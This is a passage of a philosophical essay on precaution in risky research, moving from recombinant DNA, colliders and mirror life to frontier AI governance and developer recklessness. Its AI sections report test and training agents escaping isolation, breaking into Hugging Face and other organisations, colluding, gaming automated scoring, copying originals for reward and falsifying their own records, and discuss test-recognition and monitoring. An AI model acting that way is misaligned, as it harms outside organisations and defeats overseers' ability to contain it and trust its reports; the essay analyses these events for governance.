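The rules of 1976 are easier to criticise. Biologists took well over a year to produce the first suitably weakened strain, and other work had to wait for it. Rowe and Martin had to run their experiment in a laboratory with the highest level of containment, so the rules delayed some of the evidence that later justified relaxing them. The delay was perhaps unavoidable, since Rowe and Martin were testing the danger everyone was worried about. The organisers at Asilomar also left biological weapons off the agenda, and most of the people setting the terms wanted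 to do the research themselves.

### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), people began to worry that it might create black holes or trigger a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. They also feared it might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole Earth.

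Physicists answered with the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are particles that travel through space at close to the speed of light, and when they hit a planet or a star they cause collisions much like those in a collider. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, applied the argument to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine that the European laboratory CERN was finishing near Geneva:

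1. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over the planned life of the experiments.
2. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed.
3. Nature has therefore carried out the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.
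4. The Earth and the Sun are still there, so such collisions do not destroy planets or stars.

The argument has a gap, because the Moon's survival might not show what a slow strangelet would do. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies onwards at great speed. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a fast strangelet would probably break up before it could do any damage. In a collider, however, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle may be left almost at rest inside the Earth.

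Dar and colleagues looked for slow strangelets elsewhere. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space. If this produced dangerous strangelets, some would drift into the gas from which stars form, and the stars would later explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so Dar and colleagues could calculate an upper limit on the danger from RHIC of about two in a billion per year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. This limit also has a gap, because strangelets might decay too soon to reach a star and still last long enough to do harm on Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues mention this in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the review for Brookhaven. They relied mainly on theory, which gave separate reasons to doubt each condition a disaster would require, and they saw no reason to delay the machine.

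Dar and colleagues called their limit "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's population:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths

Kent argued that nobody would have let RHIC start if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone could not justify starting it. The true risk could have been zero, as he accepted current theory implied, so 120 should not be read as the best estimate. He also showed that the reviewers had no sensible standard for what counted as safe. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation on the basis of the revised review.

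### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

The larger difficulty with such tiny figures is that the reasoning behind them may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

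A safety report supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens if it is. The total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Improving the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance of a flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a legal paper from 2017, reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's reviewers, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number by itself.

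One chance in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of error. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals, which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They note that an argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculations contain a mistake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the theory but left an important reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

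The case for RHIC also had a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only where no such disaster has happened yet. People would therefore find their own planet intact even if most planets had been destroyed, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the reviewers had assumed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found an even lower upper limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year, though the reviewers could not have known that the correction would lower it.

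One objection is that an unknown flaw could just as easily make the true risk smaller. Ord and colleagues reply that the true risk can hardly be much smaller when the reported probability is already almost zero. Another objection is that their formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They answer that such far-fetched dangers cancel out, much as the mugger's promises do.

Their own conclusion about the LHC is more doubtful. They suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has one chance in 10,000 of a serious flaw. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. Yet a flaw in the safety argument does not make dangerous particles likely. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about strangelets, which would still have to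 exist, be stable enough, have a charge that makes them dangerous and survive the collision. If the probability of disaster given a flaw is one in a million, the expected number of deaths falls to 0.65. That estimate still needs to be justified, however, and a flaw in the underlying physics could affect several of the conditions at once.

Ord and colleagues' best practical advice is to use independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. The LHC's defenders did this well. They argued that microscopic black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped charged black holes produced by cosmic rays, yet both survive. If the black holes were stable and neutral, very dense stars would have stopped them and would not have survived as long as astronomers observe.

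Brookhaven and CERN both reviewed the evidence and went ahead. Given the physics known at the time, this was probably reasonable, particularly for the LHC, whose reviewers had learned from the earlier debate. But four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, and nobody had agreed in advance on an acceptable level of risk. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help set that level long before it began. That would have been a very small burden. Even a year's delay was bearable, since CERN coped with a fourteen-month stoppage after an accident with the LHC's magnets soon after the machine first started in September 2008.

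### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and stretches of DNA. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist of such molecules throughout.

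In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Several had worked on synthetic cells, and one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to create a mirror cell but gave up the project. Immune systems recognise and destroy bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, as might the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. The bacterium could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The researchers thought creating one would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody do so, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be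 safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

Scientific and international bodies responded quickly to the warning. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. Researchers also met in Paris and Manchester that year and debated which research to restrict. The mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, is an especially difficult case. It could help chemists produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, has objected that a mirror organism is still a long way off and that broad restrictions would hold back useful work.

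The case against mirror life depends on a chain of reasoning that could be wrong, just as the case for the colliders did. But an argument for danger can survive much more doubt than an argument for safety. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the 38 researchers are mistaken, and that if they are right, creating the organism has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. The risk is still

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

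which is enormous for something with so few benefits. Chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria, so people would lose little by doing without the organisms. Gardiner's conditions for following maximin hold here about as well as they ever do, and abstention seems clearly right on present knowledge.

### What made waiting workable

| | Who could go ahead | Cost of a year's delay | What research could test beforehand |
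|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | One secret government project | Possibly a longer war | Whether hot air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it |
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of specialised laboratories | Later discoveries | Whether altered bacteria survive and infect animals |
| Colliders | One laboratory for each machine | Idle staff and later results | Whether similar natural collisions do damage |
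| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Very little | Whether immune defences work against mirror molecules |

Having few actors helped the moratorium in 1974. The experiments needed scarce skills and materials, most of the people who had them knew one another, and many depended on the same funder. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results. But having few actors is not enough, since each collider belonged to a single laboratory and neither laboratory paused.

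The harm expected from delay explains part of the difference between Trinity and Asilomar. Biologists lost a few months on some experiments, while the bomb's makers believed that every month mattered. It does not explain the collider decisions, since delay would have done fairly little harm there too, and timing probably mattered more. The public worry about RHIC arose when Brookhaven had already built the machine and was preparing to switch it on, so a reviewer who found a problem would have threatened years of work. Berg and his colleagues spoke up before an industry had grown around their technique, and the mirror-life warning came about a decade before anyone expected to create a mirror organism. In both cases, some of the people asking for restraint were giving up experiments of their own, which must have made them easier to believe.

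Biologists in the 1970s could end their restrictions because they had a clear research question. They could test weakened bacteria behind barriers and relax the rules step by step. With mirror life, immunologists can study how the body responds to mirror proteins without creating anything that reproduces, and the danger would look smaller if the body destroyed those proteins easily. But somebody would have to make a mirror bacterium to learn directly whether it would spread. A moratorium with a fixed end date would therefore suit mirror life badly, because the most important question could still be too dangerous to test when the moratorium ended.

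## Which steps in building frontier AI impose the risk

Mirror life research has one clearly dangerous step, making the organism, and scientists can decline to take it. AI companies take several steps to build and release a new system, and they can endanger outsiders before release. In 2026, AI systems that developers were still testing broke into other organisations' computers.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls a risk from such systems catastrophic if it could kill tens of thousands of people, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or seriously disrupt the social and political order. The break-ins of 2026 did far less harm than that, but they showed where a worse accident could start.

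### From training to published weights

Training sets an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. At first the model only learns to predict text, and it can do little harm because it has no way to act. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. Developers now often train models as agents that can run code and use other software, and an agent may escape its isolated environment. Training can also reward bad habits that cause trouble later. A developer can stop a training run and lock the weights away, but it cannot undo what an agent has done to somebody else's computers. The developer can study smaller models beforehand, but a larger model may have abilities they lacked.

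In an evaluation, testers measure what a finished or half-finished model can do, including dangerous tasks such as hacking. They often switch off the usual safeguards to find out what the model could do if somebody got round them. The test can therefore cause the harm it is meant to detect, as the field trial of the crop can. Testers can end the test at any time, but they cannot reverse damage outside the company. They can use weaker models beforehand to check that the test environment is isolated.

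Internal use begins when the developer's staff start using the model, for example to work on the software for its successor. The model could damage company systems or leave flaws in code that later models depend on. The company can withdraw access in minutes, but finding every flaw may take months. A trial with a few employees can reveal some problems early. Outsiders usually see little of this step. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases.

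In a controlled release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests to the model. Some customers may misuse it, and an agent may do damage while working for an honest customer. The developer can give a small group of testers access first and learn from their use. If something goes wrong, it can block users or withdraw the model, though it cannot take back help that an attacker has already received.

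Publishing the weights lets anyone copy the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, so this step is the most like sowing a crop that seeds itself. A controlled release beforehand shows how people use the model, but not what they will make of it once they can modify it.

| | Abstain | Mitigate | Postpone | Gather information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Never train models above a certain capability | Isolate and monitor agents | Hold the run until the controls are ready | Train and study a smaller model |
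| Evaluation | Leave out the most dangerous tests | Use dummy targets on a sealed network | Wait for a more secure test site | Try the isolation on weaker models |
| Internal use | Keep the model out of company work | Limit what it can access | Wait for better evidence of how it behaves | Start with a few employees |
| Controlled release | Keep the model in-house | Block dangerous requests | Delay the launch | Start with a few outside testers |
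| Publication of weights | Never publish them | Publish a less capable version | Wait until defences have improved | See how easily experts can remove the safeguards |

The responses are harder to combine than they appear in the table. To find out whether a model is safe to release, a developer has to train it and then test it. Gathering information for one decision therefore means accepting the risk of the step before it.

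### How tests and training runs reached outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. As OpenAI reported in August, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They ran code there and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its tests until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a security incident.

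The test contained 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR estimates that 1,200 agents which should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information.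 The counts are therefore approximate, but METR and OpenAI agree on the main events.

The break-in happened during a test, but the behaviour had begun in training. In May, agents in training runs had tried to get round their restrictions, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. OpenAI later found that unauthorised probing of its systems became more frequent during one of the research model's training runs. In another case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original and copied it. The scoring program rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

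OpenAI staff saw some of this at the time. One team noticed agents on the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, and those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July agents overloaded an internal service, and the company discovered that they had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The restart is the hardest decision to defend, because the isolation had just failed and the company had made only a day or two of repairs.

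Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had the same problem. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, and the incidents went back to April.

A smaller incident on 20 September happened during training. An agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). By then OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its controls.

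### What the developers did next

OpenAI first contained the damage by stopping the hacking test and, on 25 July, all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used this postponement for mitigation, tightening the isolation of its research systems and extending its monitoring.

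OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Meanwhile it trained smaller models to see how they behaved, so it also used the delay to gather information. It restarted the run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements had come into force, and said it was still holding back some smaller experiments. The hold had a clear purpose, but OpenAI did not specify in its August announcement which findings would end or extend it, so outsiders could not judge whether the evidence had justified the restart.

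OpenAI estimates that monitoring models as a precaution takes about 20% as much computing power as running them, though the share varies a lot between tasks. This estimate doesn't include the added burden of the pauses.

The hacking ability of OpenAI's next model, Astra, raised a separate problem. On 7 August OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework. On 1 September it confirmed that rating. The same day, it restricted the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and that OpenAI will watch how the model performs with these testers before widening access. Restricting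 access in this way combines mitigation with information gathering, like planting the crop on one island first. It mainly protects against misuse by customers and does much less about agents that exceed their instructions inside OpenAI, which was the problem in July.

At the end of September OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. This is postponement if OpenAI intends to correct the model and release it later, or abstention from that one release if it has given the model up for good. Neither would remove the risk from using the model inside the company. The broader pause after the incident of 20 September addressed that risk more directly,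 because it covered training, testing and other work in which OpenAI's most capable models could use tools.

Anthropic's response is the hardest to classify. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Halting evaluations postpones gathering information, which is sensible if a test endangers outsiders more than its results would protect them. But if the company keeps training or releasing models in the meantime, it will have less evidence about what they can do.

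Information gathering can also follow an accident. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigators to trace an AI system's misbehaviour to its causes, including the training runs that may have reinforced it, and to check whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A developer that resumes training before the investigation ends has to rely mostly on its own account of what went wrong.

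### Why passing a test may show little

Even a perfectly contained test might not reveal how a model will behave later. Häggström made this case in August 2025, when he wrote about the "bankruptcy" of AI evaluations. He gave three reasons:

1. No finite number of tests can cover all the situations a model will meet. Users went on discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release.
2. A capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers can trust the results only if the model is unable or not inclined to deceive them, which is part of what they are trying to establish.
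3. Testing is already a form of internal use. If a model is dangerously good at manipulating people, it may manipulate the testers.

The events of 2026 support the first and third reasons fairly well. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed and that its staff saw while using a model built for long tasks. The Hugging Face agents did their damage during an evaluation, although they attacked computers and did not need to manipulate anyone.

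The evidence on deception is more mixed. The agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not change the logs that its graders and monitors read, and that it saw little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. The agents were also trying to score higher, whereas Häggström worries about models that deliberately score low. A model that cheats its way to a high score on a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is, so the error is on the cautious side. Falsified records are a bigger problem in tests of whether a model obeys its instructions, because they may hide disobedience.

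Häggström goes too far in concluding that the procedure is circular and therefore, strictly speaking, useless. Suppose a model has the same odds and stakes as the technology in the numerical example. Suppose also that the free test described there would flag 80% of harmful models if none recognised the test, but fewer if some did.

| Share of harmful models the test flags | Chance that a model which passes is harmful | Expected value of using only a model that passes |
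|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 75.5 |
| 40% | 3.4% | 55.5 |
| 19% | 4.5% | 45 |
| 0% | 5.5% | 35.5 |

Using the model untested is worth 45, so the test is still worth following if half of the harmful models it would have caught hide. It becomes useless only when it catches fewer than about one in five. In the last row, a pass makes a model slightly more likely to be harmful, since the test rejects some safe models and no harmful ones. In practice, a developer doesn't know which row applies. Running more tests of the same kind may not help, because a model that recognises one of them will probably recognise the next.

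Developers reply that they don't rely on a single round of tests. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company policies provide for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting if the safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI defends what it calls iterative deployment. When its long-task model misbehaved, it paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then let some staff use the model again. This is a good answer to Häggström's first objection as long as the early failures are small and repairable, but it doesn't address a failure that is catastrophic the first time.

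Another reply is that monitoring can catch what tests miss, because it covers the model's real work. OpenAI's system examines an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company believes the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But it made that judgement in hindsight, and an alert had not been enough on 27 June. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts is therefore probably as important as the detector. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A longer-term worry is that if the defending models are trained in a similar way to the agents they watch, both may fail for the same reason.

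OpenAI also points out that it ran the July tests without the safeguards in the versions its customers use. In later experiments, the instructions and software from its products reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. If this preliminary result holds up, it is reassuring about the products. But it also means that behaviour can change greatly with the setting, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

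### Safety cases

With so many imperfect kinds of evidence, somebody has to explain why they add up to enough. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators and companies have long used safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl and colleagues divide one into four parts and sketch an example for an AI model:

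- the objective, such as a chance of less than one in ten million a year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths;
- the argument, for instance that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried;
- the evidence, such as test results and reports from outside experts;
- the scope, which states who may use the model, with what safeguards, and how much it may improve before the developer needs a new case.

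The developer writes the safety case, an independent reviewer ideally examines it, and then a board or regulator decides. Everyone is to assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the Wingspread statement did.

No developer could support the one-in-ten-million figure by direct observation. By the same reasoning that required about 300 clean tests of a barrier, this would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. A developer would therefore have to rely on an argument that the risk is that low, and as with the colliders, the chance that the argument is wrong may be far larger than one in ten million.

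The simplest argument is that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, but this stops working as models improve. OpenAI could no longer use it for Astra's hacking abilities. A developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to show either reliably for much more dangerous systems. They also report the criticism that safety cases create false assurance because good ones are very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most people who use them think they do.

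Another question is when a developer should have to present a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, but a case made only at deployment comes too late to prevent an accident during testing. Buhl and colleagues also concentrate on deployment but suggest that a safety case could inform the decision to begin a training run. The argument for requiring one that early is now much stronger. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction by requiring Astra to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before more staff could use it. This is a weaker requirement than a safety case because the developer does not have to explain why the evaluation is good enough.

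A safety case for training might have helped in 2026. It would have had to state that agents could not reach the internet, and OpenAI staff saw in late May that some of them could. That would have invalidated the case, and the runs that depended on it would have had to stop. But this works only if the people who notice the problem know that the assumption matters and have the authority to act, and a written safety case does not ensure either by itself. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the agents' message board or understand the significance of their communication.

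### Whether safety measures make the final disaster worse

A more radical objection applies to mitigation in general. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

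1. An AI system will eventually fail badly, which they take to mean that it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI is likely to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They think the obvious replies don't refute the reasoning.

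Suppose, for example, that AI gains one unit of power a year, and that a failure in year *n* does *n* units of damage. Without safety measures, the chance of a failure is 50% each year, so the first one comes in year 2 on average. With them, the chance is 10% each year, and the first failure comes in year 10 on average. If development never stops, the safety measures make the expected damage from the first failure five times as large.

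Now suppose that developers stop after five years, and that the danger ends when they do. The chance of no failure is 59% with safety measures and only 3% without them, and the expected damage is 1.14 with them and 1.78 without. In this example, the measures reduce expected damage if development stops within seven years, but increase it if development continues for eight or longer.

The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise. Cappelen and colleagues defend this premise by pointing out that safety always relies on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precision, while almost any careless use of great power can do damage. These are good reasons to doubt that anybody can make ever more powerful AI safe forever, but they give no reason to think that nobody will ever stop building it. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention that people might choose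 not to build extremely powerful AI. Their argument is strongest against relying on safeguards without limiting capability.

The argument also counts only the first failure. A climber who breaks bones in a fall goes home, but AI developers may carry on after an accident. The closest example so far is the Hugging Face breach, though it was far too small to count as such a failure. OpenAI restarted its largest training run within seven weeks. If developers resume after every accident, refusing safety measures only adds early disasters to the later ones. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a good early safety record might attract money and bring on the final disaster sooner, though they accept that the balance is complicated.

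They make the more useful concession that a measure that helps the climber get higher may be a good idea even if she is certain to fall, because it can also soften the fall. For example, she can grab handles fixed to the rock on her way down. Strong isolation is similar for AI because it can limit the damage when an agent misbehaves.

Whether a safeguard works like the chalk depends largely on what the developer would have done without it. OpenAI restarted its largest training run after putting new safeguards in place. If it would otherwise have abandoned the run, the safeguards led it to expose people to a risk they would not have faced. If it would have restarted anyway, perhaps because it feared its rivals would not wait, the safeguards made people safer.

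## Are frontier AI developers reckless or negligent?

Even if a company expects its rivals to go ahead with a dangerous training run, that doesn't show it has a right to do the same. Olle Häggström thinks the leading AI companies have no such right. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (August 2025), he imagines a taxi ride with one's two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Nearly everybody would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

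Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from the release, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked the people he may endanger. Häggström thinks all these differences make Altman's duty to hold back stronger than the driver's. The lack of permission clearly does, but the effect of the other differences is less clear, since an unknown probability may be far below 1% and a useful AI model offers much more than the driver's five minutes.

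His charge of recklessness rests on four premises:

1. Building and releasing ever more capable AI exposes everyone to a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. The developers know this.
3. The benefits do not justify the risk.
4. The developers could do otherwise.

A developer can be reckless in Munthe's sense without knowing about the risk. The second premise therefore matters mainly for blame and for legal recklessness, which usually requires awareness of the risk.

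### Whether the risk is substantial

Häggström argues that it is possible to build machines far better than people at whatever it takes to seize control of the world, and that companies may do so fairly soon. Unless somebody makes sure such a machine shares human values, he says, it may pursue other goals at our expense. He puts the present risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages. The argument is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it is mostly about what may happen, so neither that figure nor any other follows from it.

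Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, especially for dangerous tasks, and to give a system control over important tasks only after it has proved reliable on less important ones. They trust familiar safeguards such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing the wrong goals, a speculative risk because nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero.

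The break-in at Hugging Face counts against part of this view, because the agents used access that nobody had meant to give them, before anyone had judged them reliable. But the damage was limited, and OpenAI responded with fairly ordinary security measures, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their doubts about the probability also help developers less than it may seem. If nobody can say whether the risk is zero or 20%, the first premise is unproven, but developers are then making decisions for everyone while knowing very little about the danger.

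Expert estimates of the catastrophic risk from AI vary too widely to settle how large it is. A list on the SSC Podcast (2023) runs from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. People working on AI safety averaged about 30%. The list covered only people who were already concerned, and they were not all answering the same question. In a broader survey of 2,778 AI researchers (Grace et al., 2024), between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Researchers know how AI works, but nobody has a record of successful predictions about extinction.

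The first premise does not need a double-digit figure, however. With eight billion people alive, a risk of one in 1,000 means eight million expected deaths. Even one in a million means 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat that calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses leads to the same puzzles as Pascal's wager. But anyone who says the risk is too small to matter is making a strong claim that needs evidence.

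Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. That is a sensible rule for a regulator. But a developer's failure to show this does not mean that the risk is high, so the failure supports a charge of negligence better than one of recklessness.

### What the companies' leaders knew

Altman wrote in February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In interviews in 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10% to 25% the same year. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024), over 350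 people signed it. In September 2025 Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

Häggström concludes that the leaders of frontier AI developers can't claim to be unaware of the danger, and he is right about AI development as a whole. But an executive can think that AI may eventually destroy humanity and still believe, perhaps correctly, that his company's next model will not. Similarly, someone who knows that road traffic kills over a million people a year is not reckless every time he drives to work. To show that an executive knowingly took a substantial risk with a particular model, a critic needs evidence about that model. OpenAI provided such evidence in August 2026 when it warned about Astra's hacking abilities.

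The leaders may have issued some of their warnings to impress investors or influence legislators. An executive who did not believe his own warnings would be less aware of the risk, but he would also have misled the public about it.

### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Anthropic says AI could speed up scientific discovery, transform health care and improve education. If AI cured several major diseases, it could save tens of millions of lives within a few years. The comparison between the taxi and GPT-5 therefore works only if the danger is also very large.

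In 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, Aaronson wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that his "Faust parameter" might be as high as 2%. He defined it as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest risk of extinction at which someone would let AI development continue.

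The Faust parameter is the level of risk a person judges tolerable, not an estimate of the actual risk. Aaronson separately estimated the chance that the AI race will play a central part in humanity's extinction, also at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

A 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths, which is nearly three times the number of people who now die each year from all causes. It may still be worth taking if AI removes other threats. Suppose those threats have a 10% chance of ending humanity this century, and advanced AI would halve it. The chance of survival with AI is then

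0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

compared with 90% without it. On survival alone, AI would be worth building as long as its own risk was below about 5%. Aaronson's position is therefore coherent, though it depends heavily on how much AI would reduce the other dangers, which is as uncertain as the danger from AI itself.

But if the taxi does not jump, its passengers can still cross the canal five minutes later, when the bridge comes down. Similarly, developers cannot justify a hasty release by citing everything AI may ever do for medicine. If a slower and safer programme would bring the same cures a few years later, haste gains only those few years of benefit. That gain may still be large, because many people would die while waiting for a cure. This distinction between delaying the benefits and losing them seems the most useful point in Häggström's comparison, although he does not draw it out himself.

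### How a tolerable risk accumulates

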